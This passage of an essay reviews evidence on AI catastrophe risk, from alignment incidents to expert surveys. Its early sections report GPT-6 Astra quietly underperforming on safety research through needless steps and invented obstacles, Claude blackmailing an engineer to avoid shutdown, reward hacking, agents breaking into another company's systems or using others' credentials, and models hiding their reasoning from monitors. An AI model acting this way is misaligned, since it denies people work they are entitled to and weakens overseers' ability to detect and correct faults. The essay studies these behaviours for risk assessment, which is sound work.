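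The 9% could be reassuring, because it seems to show that a model becomes honest when its grader rewards honesty, but that honesty may last only as long as the model expects to be graded. The evidence is also limited, because it comes from one training run of an older model, on mostly short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways.

It is also unclear how far such habits spread. In 2025, Owain Evans and his co-authors trained a model to write insecure code and found that it became immoral in general, recommending theft and violence as ways to make money. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a study at Anthropic in August 2026 got nearly the opposite result. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated readily on graded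 tasks, but on tests that involved neither hacking nor grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would misbehave on such requests if the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

This somewhat supports the hope that an agent whose goal is a high score would tamper with the score and leave the rest of the world alone. The Hugging Face incident counts against it. TechRadar treats the break-in as reward hacking, and if that is right, agents broke into another company's computers to get a high score.

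### Work left undone without notice

In August 2026, researchers at OpenAI noticed that GPT-6 Astra was oddly bad at helping with safety research. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then moved quickly after the researcher switched to another model.

OpenAI tested whether its models perform worse on safety research by giving them pairs of technically identical programming tasks. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one task look like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, according to OpenAI's report as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on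 Safety Research Tasks*.

OpenAI then removed some of the runs to see what explained the difference. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* gives the results:

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs in which the model's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs in which that reasoning showed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

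The last row suggests that Astra did less when it had ethical qualms about a task. The qualms may not have been the cause, because the runs that raised them may also have been harder. But telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which also suggests that the qualms mattered. Some safety research, such as training a model to evade monitoring, looks alarming out of context, and OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. It found no sign in Astra's reasoning that the model was strategically obstructing safety research, but could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

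An OpenAI employee who posts as roon argued that people were drawing the wrong lesson, since the model seemed uncomfortable with the tasks and had no grand scheme. Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would just tell the user it did not want to help. Nanda's point seems more important for judging the risk, because people can correct a fault only if they notice it, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of these sessions. Researchers found the problem because their own work was suffering. The gap had grown from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not established why.

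### Training that improves behaviour

Developers can also make their models behave better, sometimes with surprisingly little data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes acted unethically to reach a goal in fictional scenarios. In one scenario, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

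Anthropic's researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

The researchers then trained the model on examples less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The model improved as much as it had with the larger set, using about one twenty-eighth as much text, and also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. In separate experiments, training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

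A model that learned to advise people well also behaved better itself in situations it had not seen in training. This is evidence that developers can do more than patch faults one at a time. But Kutasov and colleagues do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating, which is the central problem in the Hugging Face affair. They also had no systematic evidence about how the methods would work on more capable models.

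### Why a staged test is not a forecast

A test score can be a poor guide to how a model will behave in use if the model was trained on scenarios like those in the test. Anthropic found this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

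After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's better result did not carry over to a different kind of simulation, in which AISI found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks, as Mint reports.

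A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which some models, those that reasoned a lot about how they were being assessed, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect such models to behave better during tests. A test can therefore overstate or understate how well a model behaves in real use, and adding a safety margin to the score cannot correct for this.

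Tests are better for comparing models. In the same study, models that scored higher on the tests also tended to do better in real use. Gray Swan's results are probably most useful for comparison too. They give a good reason to prefer a model that cheats 0.8% of the time to one that cheats 62.8% of the time, but a bank should not expect either figure to hold in its own use.

Comparing models may become harder if some recognise tests more readily than others. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Cheating can also distort tests of ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that a model may seem to have solved a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw in it.

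### Why the absence of a disaster is not proof of safety

The absence of a disaster so far does not prove that AI is safe. A clean record is evidence of safety, but often weak evidence. If a model fails in 1% of cases, there is about a 5% chance that it will pass 300 tests in a row. A company that then used it for a million tasks would see about 10,000 failures. Similarly, if the chance of a catastrophe were 5% a year, three years would pass without one about 86% of the time, so we could learn little from three quiet years about whether the chance was 5% or zero.

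The limited abilities of present agents may help explain why none has caused a catastrophe. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that predates the Hugging Face break-in, lists 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. It also judged that the agents were far from able to set up a copy of themselves that could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

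That is reassuring about the agents METR studied, because it is based on what they could do, but it does not show that a more capable agent with the same habits would be harmless. Kutasov and colleagues also distinguish between a model's capabilities and its tendencies. In May, they thought models were not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail people to pose a catastrophic risk, but they added that their audits could not rule out catastrophic actions by Claude Opus 4.5.

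Monitoring may also catch fewer problems in future. Developers rely partly on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Bensinger reports that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to disguise that reasoning, though it cannot yet do so consistently on complicated problems. GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading such monitoring in some tests. OpenAI now uses other AI agents to search for failures too rare to appear in ordinary use. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating lost records without telling the user.

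### Help for attackers

The risk from misuse depends on how much harm AI makes possible, and the best public evidence is about hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and then writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw.

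Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits than earlier models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

The advance in finding flaws is harder to judge. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. Greater ability may not explain all of this increase, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for it. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its clearer advantage was that it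 generally raised fewer false alarms, which saves people a lot of checking.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found improved capabilities, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. In a simulation that every other model had failed, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. AISI could not determine whether the model could do much against well-defended systems, as Quinn reports. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that in May people still had to direct such models and check their results.

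AI systems' hacking abilities are changing quickly. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find new flaws and develop attacks on secure systems without human help. Expert opinion has also shifted. According to foxphilip in *5 Takes on Mythos*, the International AI Safety Report treated AI-assisted hacking as largely hypothetical in 2025, but its 2026 edition describes real cases, including partly autonomous attacks by state-level groups.

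AI makes attackers more capable, but none of this shows that they could use it to cause a global catastrophe. Defenders can use the same models, and companies found many of this spring's recorded flaws in their own software. Epoch AI expects that wide access to such models would force companies to repair flaws much faster or face many more successful attacks.

The evidence is less direct for biological weapons, which could do more harm. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biology and chemistry, below "Critical". The model scored slightly lower than its predecessor on the company's high-level biology tests, but slightly higher on the hardest ones. Gray Swan's tracker shows that models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. These results suggest that some models have relevant knowledge and that a persistent user may be able to obtain it.

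A model's exam results do not establish that someone with little training could do the laboratory work with the model's help. To measure that, researchers would have to give AI to one group of people and not to another, and compare how far each group got with a harmless version of the work.

### The speed of progress

The faster AI improves, the less time people have to correct mistakes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

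An intelligence explosion would also require AI to do AI research well, and agents working alone have not been very good at it. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had made 82 improvements, which together made training 33 times faster. By METR's very uncertain estimate, each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. The agents started from a highly optimised program and could spend up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for about four such improvements. The agents made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

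Contests like this are an imperfect guide to work at the leading companies. METR (2026) notes that most benchmarks of AI research do not compare the agents with people, or compare them over only one length of time. Agents that do well on textbook problems may still be unable to improve the highly optimised methods that the companies use. The six models are also no longer the newest. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the first of its public models to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

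The contest results are compatible with METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's work on its models. A researcher who directs many agents can get much more done even if each agent would make little progress on the whole problem alone.

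## Estimating how likely a catastrophe is

Tests of today's models cannot give the probability of a catastrophe that depends on future models, so anyone who wants a number has to add judgement. One method is to break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. Suppose a sceptic and a worrier give these estimates for the present century:

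| Step | Sceptic | Worrier | Worrier ÷ sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI arrives | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| It is misaligned, or someone misuses it | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Safeguards fail | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| The result is a global catastrophe | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| All four | about 1% | about 19% | about 20 |

The worrier and the sceptic nearly agree that advanced AI is coming, and on the next two steps the worrier's figure is at most double the sceptic's. Yet their totals differ by a factor of 20, because the differences multiply. They disagree most about how much damage a failure would do. If the sceptic adopted the worrier's figure for that step alone, her total would rise from 1% to about 5%.

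Someone who finds both sets of estimates equally believable should put the risk at about 10%, the average of the two totals. The 50% chance that the worrier is right contributes more than nine percentage points of that, so being unsure is not a reason to adopt the sceptic's number.

### What the chain leaves out

The steps are often connected. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the leading developers are careful. Careful developers have a 10% chance of building a misaligned system and a 10% chance that their safeguards fail. For careless developers, the figures are 70% and 50%. The averages are the sceptic's 40% and 30%, which multiply to 12%. But both failures occur in 1% of the careful cases and 35% of the careless ones, which averages 18%. The sceptic would have to raise her total by half, because carelessness that produces a misaligned system also tends to produce bad safeguards.

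An estimate based on a single chain can also leave out other routes to a catastrophe. If misuse, loss of control and gradual handover each had an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be almost 9%.

The number of steps also affects the total. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give a combined chance of only 11%, so a person can make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and being slightly unsure of each. The chain can help two people find where they disagree, but the total is no more reliable than the guesses behind it.

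### Surveys of researchers

Some computer scientists were concerned about this risk long before the recent boom in AI. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie gave almost no details of the method, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. The poll is too limited to support a probability estimate.

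At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, the median participant put the chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone before 2100 at 5% (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*). The median for AI killing at least a billion people was also 5%, so participants apparently thought an AI that killed a billion people would probably go on to kill everyone. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

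Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist one day. They defined it as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, the last of which meant an existential catastrophe. On average they gave that outcome 18%, but the groups differed a lot:

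| Group | Replies | Average for existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 6% |

Two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The 8% is probably a better guide to what leading technical researchers thought, though it comes from only 29 people. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* records an objection from Tom Ziemke, one of the respondents, that the question forced people who doubted such AI would ever exist to assume that it would. Turning the 18% into an overall probability would require multiplying it by the chance that the technology arrives,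 as in the first step of the chain.

Machine learning researchers were less worried in 2019. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), their median estimate for an outcome as bad as extinction was 2%, again assuming that high-level machine intelligence exists.

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading venues. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5%, and 38% of respondents put it at 10% or more. Although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

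As of October 2025, AI Impacts had not published the 2024 results. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%. A quarter of the researchers said 1% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more.

In the newest survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In 2023, when Grace and her colleagues asked researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one and 38% a faster one. The questions and samples differ, so the comparison is only weak evidence that opinion has shifted.

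### Who answers

People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme example. Before an event at Harvard University, people who had chosen to attend put the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment at 50% on average. When AI researchers answered the question this one was adapted from, their average was 16% and their median was 5%.

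Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took its survey, so a similar bias is possible. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think any such bias is small. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the organisers paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. The strongest reason is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried.

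Some bias surely remains. Women were about a third less likely than average to take part, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, but those who did gave higher estimates of the risk. A perfectly representative sample might therefore have a median somewhat above or below 5%, though a median near zero seems very unlikely.

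### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023, Grace and her colleagues gave each researcher one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
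| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers are inconsistent, because extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances and so cannot be more likely. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the two medians were the same in the 2022 survey. Perhaps people find a disaster more believable when the question includes how it would happen.

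The averages are about two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The median describes the typical researcher's view well, but the average is the better guide for someone who thinks all respondents are equally likely to be right.

Wording has a much larger effect on the general public. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how they were asked. The very low estimates came from people who had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that an AI researcher who meant one in a million would hardly write 5% when 0% and 1% were available. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or higher numbers. This is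 a fair defence of the AI researchers' answers, but it gives no reason to trust a poll of the public on this question.

It is also unclear which outcome the researchers had in mind. AI Impacts acknowledges that some may have been thinking mostly of disempowerment, so reporting a 5% chance of extinction overstates their answers.

### Skilled forecasters

AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill in prediction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, tried to persuade each other and mostly failed. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

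Some of the gap may come from who took part. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some also comes from expectations about how far the technology will advance. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk when they assumed that AI would reach or approach human level.

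The institute later checked the 38 of 172 forecasts whose outcomes were known, and reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

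Across all 38 questions, which included energy and weapons, the groups were about equally accurate, and people who did well were no more or less worried about the long run than people who did badly. The results therefore do not show that the experts are also right about extinction. The groups did not always underestimate progress, since both expected climate technology to advance faster than it did. The check weakens one possible reason for the superforecasters' low figure, a belief that AI would advance slowly, but it does not show how dangerous fast-moving AI would be.

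The institute now also surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month, in a project that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. In May and June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios:

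| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The experts think rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt. Some of the less worried forecasters expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe on this scale happens.

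Much higher figures often refer to much smaller disasters. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's reasoning between rounds. They counted a loss of 100 billion dollars as catastrophic, which a single hurricane can cause. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments took no further measures. The figure for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, at least 20 times the panel's estimates for 2030.

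The panel's own answers show the same pattern. Its median expert estimated a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage.

### When advanced AI might arrive

The median respondent in Michie's poll expected human-level AI in 50 years, which would have been 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that this estimate was more cautious than those in almost all later surveys, despite the field's reputation for wild early promises. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040.

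In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Nobody knows why they are 69 years apart, but respondents may have been thinking about when employers would replace their staff, and not only when they could.

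In the survey a year earlier, the date for all tasks had been 2060. The researchers now put it 13 years earlier, but their median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, when one might have expected it to rise.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives more recent estimates, from April and May 2026. The panel's median expert saw an 80% chance that by 2100 most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. The institute defined this as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If that happened, the median date was 2050, which implies about a 40% chance by 2050.

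These forecasts may be too slow again. The experts' median forecast for when AI would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% reliability, was 2030. During the survey, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of about three hours. If that length doubled every four months, as METR's earlier results suggested, it would pass eight hours before the end of 2026. Software tasks are only part of what advanced AI would have to do, but this is a reason to give more weight to the panel's figures for rapid progress.

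### Personal estimates

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and deep learning pioneer, said that 10% did not seem unreasonable but that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports estimates ranging from near zero, from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

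Hubinger's estimate is further above the surveys' than it looks, because it covers only the next decade. A 5% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.5% per decade, so his estimate is about 20 times as high. It makes sense only for someone who expects extremely capable AI very soon. Hubinger sees more of Anthropic's work than an outsider does, but he also chose a career in preventing this kind of disaster, so his view may not be typical of informed people.

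Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support such percentages and that they make a wild claim sound scientific. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, likewise complains that nobody can prove or disprove them. Humanity's survival to 2036 would fit an estimate of 10% nearly as well as one of 0.1%. The difficulty of testing these estimates is a good reason to ignore the difference between 10% and 12%. But it applies just as much to the estimate of people who are confident that the risk is zero, and they also have to decide what to do.

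Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, makes a more specific objection in the same article. He argues that an AI that had designed a deadly virus would probably still fail to make it, because making a virus is like building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. Someone who finds this convincing can lower their estimate for one step in the chain, the chance that a failure becomes a catastrophe, at least for the biological route.

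### The range that remains

Most of the group estimates for extinction or something comparable fall between about 0.4% and 10%, leaving out the most extreme individuals and the surveys that count much smaller disasters. Müller and Bostrom's 18% is higher, mainly because of the conference participants. The range summarizes informed guesses, and the true probability could lie outside it, but it is narrow enough to help with some decisions.

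The world has about 8.3 billion people. A billion-dollar research programme that reduced the risk of extinction by one hundredth of its present size would save about 330,000 lives in expectation at the low end of the range, at a cost of roughly $3,000 per life. At the high end, it would cost about $120 per life. A funder who believed the research would work that well should pay for it in either case. A commenter on Hanania's article similarly argued that extinction risks of 2% and 17% both call for trying to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude.

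When a measure against the risk does serious harm itself, whether it is worth taking can depend on which estimate of the risk is used. Imagine a long pause in AI development that reduces the risk by a tenth but leads to ten million deaths because new medicines arrive later. The pause would save more lives than are lost only if the risk is above about 1.2%, so it would be worthwhile by this measure at the experts' estimate of 3% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%.

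## What to conclude when experts are not worried

Before 2015, few AI specialists raised the danger of a catastrophe without being asked, and those who thought it was small rarely published their reasons. This silence could mean that specialists had good reasons not to worry, or that they had never given the question much thought.

### The AAAI panel

One group of specialists did study the long-term effects of AI on society. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of AAAI, convened a panel on the subject and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University and Andrew Ng. Stuart Russell was not a member. After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in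 California.

Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, a new way of modifying genetic material. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) hoped to match the biologists' sense of responsibility and to write something as short and readable as the biologists' report. They thought the two situations were otherwise different, because the biologists had faced sudden advances and had recently halted some of their research, while AI had progressed gradually, at a pace its researchers openly described as somewhat disappointing.

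The panel divided its work among three groups. The first examined popular hopes and fears about AI and was sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and drawing attention to shorter-term problems. It also wanted more research on understanding and verifying complex computer systems, so that they would behave unexpectedly less often. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely the different versions were.

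The second group was concerned about misuse. It imagined malicious software that would study people or organisations for a long time and then secretly do them serious harm. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case, but the panel recommended working on defences before one appeared. The third group discussed ethics and law, including who should pay when an autonomous system makes an expensive mistake.

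The panel's scepticism deserves some weight, because its members were accomplished researchers who had spent months on the subject and reviewed earlier writing about it. But the interim report does not set out the reasons that the panel wanted scientists to share with the public, so outsiders cannot check them. It also seems premature to reassure the public about an intelligence explosion while asking for research into how likely one is. Perhaps the members were confident that the probability was low and only wanted a better estimate, but the report gives no estimate.

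### Treating silence as evidence

Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007. He recalls in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) that he could follow the basic logic but felt unqualified to judge it, so he gave most weight to the fact that few people with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI. He still thought that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame many people laughed off the discussion (GiveWell blog, 2010), but he did not think MIRI was a good place to donate.

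Karnofsky put the problem to MIRI's staff in February 2011. He wrote in his notes that the famous people who "ought to know better" mostly ignored MIRI's arguments, and that the best-placed people he knew personally disagreed with them for much the same reasons he did. MIRI's staff replied that Jaan Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal, had found none and had become a donor.

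Tallinn's search is better evidence than a count of endorsements, because he asked people for their objections. It is still fairly weak, since a busy engineer may have no answer ready to an unfamiliar argument but might find a good one after a month's work. In a GiveWell (2011) transcript, Tallinn also quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of artificial general intelligence. Looks had told a conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, even if it was annoying to admit that he was right.

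In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky argued that if MIRI was arguing well for claims with such enormous implications, it should have won more impressive endorsements. MIRI's supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he found no public statement from either agreeing with MIRI's specific views. He suspected that computer scientists had a strong counterargument they had not bothered to state. His best guess at that counterargument was his own distinction between tools and agents, which friends in technical fields often found intuitive.

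This inference works when experts are more likely to stay silent about theories they can refute than about theories they can't. Imagine 200 alarming theories, and suppose experts have good counterarguments to only 100 of them. They stay silent about 90 of those 100, because they rarely bother to refute ideas they consider silly. They stay silent about only 20 of the other 100, because somebody would normally take up such an important problem. Experts are then silent about 110 theories, and they have good counterarguments to 90 of those, or 82%. Someone who started with even odds should therefore become fairly confident that the experts have an answer.

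The calculation assumes that experts usually speak up when a warning is sound, and that computer scientists are the right experts. Karnofsky already had a reason to doubt the second assumption. In comments on his conversation with Tallinn, quoted in *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011), he attributed their disagreements more to philosophy and social science than to computer science. They differed over how to act on low probabilities and how people would probably use an AI. Programmers have no special authority on either question, so Karnofsky could have given their silence less weight in 2011.

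### Three interviews in 2014

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's questions, or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. In early 2014 his staff interviewed three senior professors. The published notes are GiveWell's summaries, so the wording may not be the professors' own.

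Mitchell thought that advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014). He considered computer viruses and the handling of private data more serious. He argued that criminals have a clear incentive to write better viruses, whereas researchers have little incentive to build an AI that threatens society.

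This is a good argument against someone building a dangerous AI on purpose, but a weaker one against an accident. Mitchell described how an accident might happen in the very long run. His group had built a system that learned language by reading, and researchers were interested in letting such systems send emails or host web pages. If such a system became too sophisticated for people to understand and had some motive to hide what it was doing, it might cause unexpected harm. He thought it made sense to think "at least a little bit" about such problems.

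Russell was more worried. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he said that the case for waiting had weakened over the previous five to ten years, since progress had sped up and even marginal improvements in AI could be worth billions of dollars. He gave four reasons why his field neglected the long-term risks:

- The subject had long belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials, so some researchers did not take it seriously.
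- Researchers who believed in the benefits of AI sometimes took talk of risk as an attack by people who feared technology.
- Most researchers worked on near-term problems, and studying abstract long-term risks would take time away from their projects.
- The field was large and fragmented, and no international organisation offered definitive guidance on ethics and good practice.

He also thought researchers lacked a technical framework for studying the risks rigorously. He suggested gathering about a dozen of them for a week or two to create one.

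None of this is evidence that AI is safe, and all of it would keep researchers quiet even if the warnings were sound. Suppose that experts would stay silent about 80 of the 100 theories they have no good answer to, instead of 20. They are now silent about 170 theories and have good counterarguments to 90 of them, or 53%, which is hardly more than the 50% we started with. The silence of thousands of researchers adds little evidence if they all avoid the subject for the same reasons.

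Russell wanted his colleagues to take the risks seriously, so he may have underrated their reasons for not doing so. The third professor, Dietterich, differed somewhat, saying that the AI community was concerned about the dangers to society and considered safety research legitimate, though funding agencies preferred work that made AI more capable (GiveWell, *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014*, 2014).

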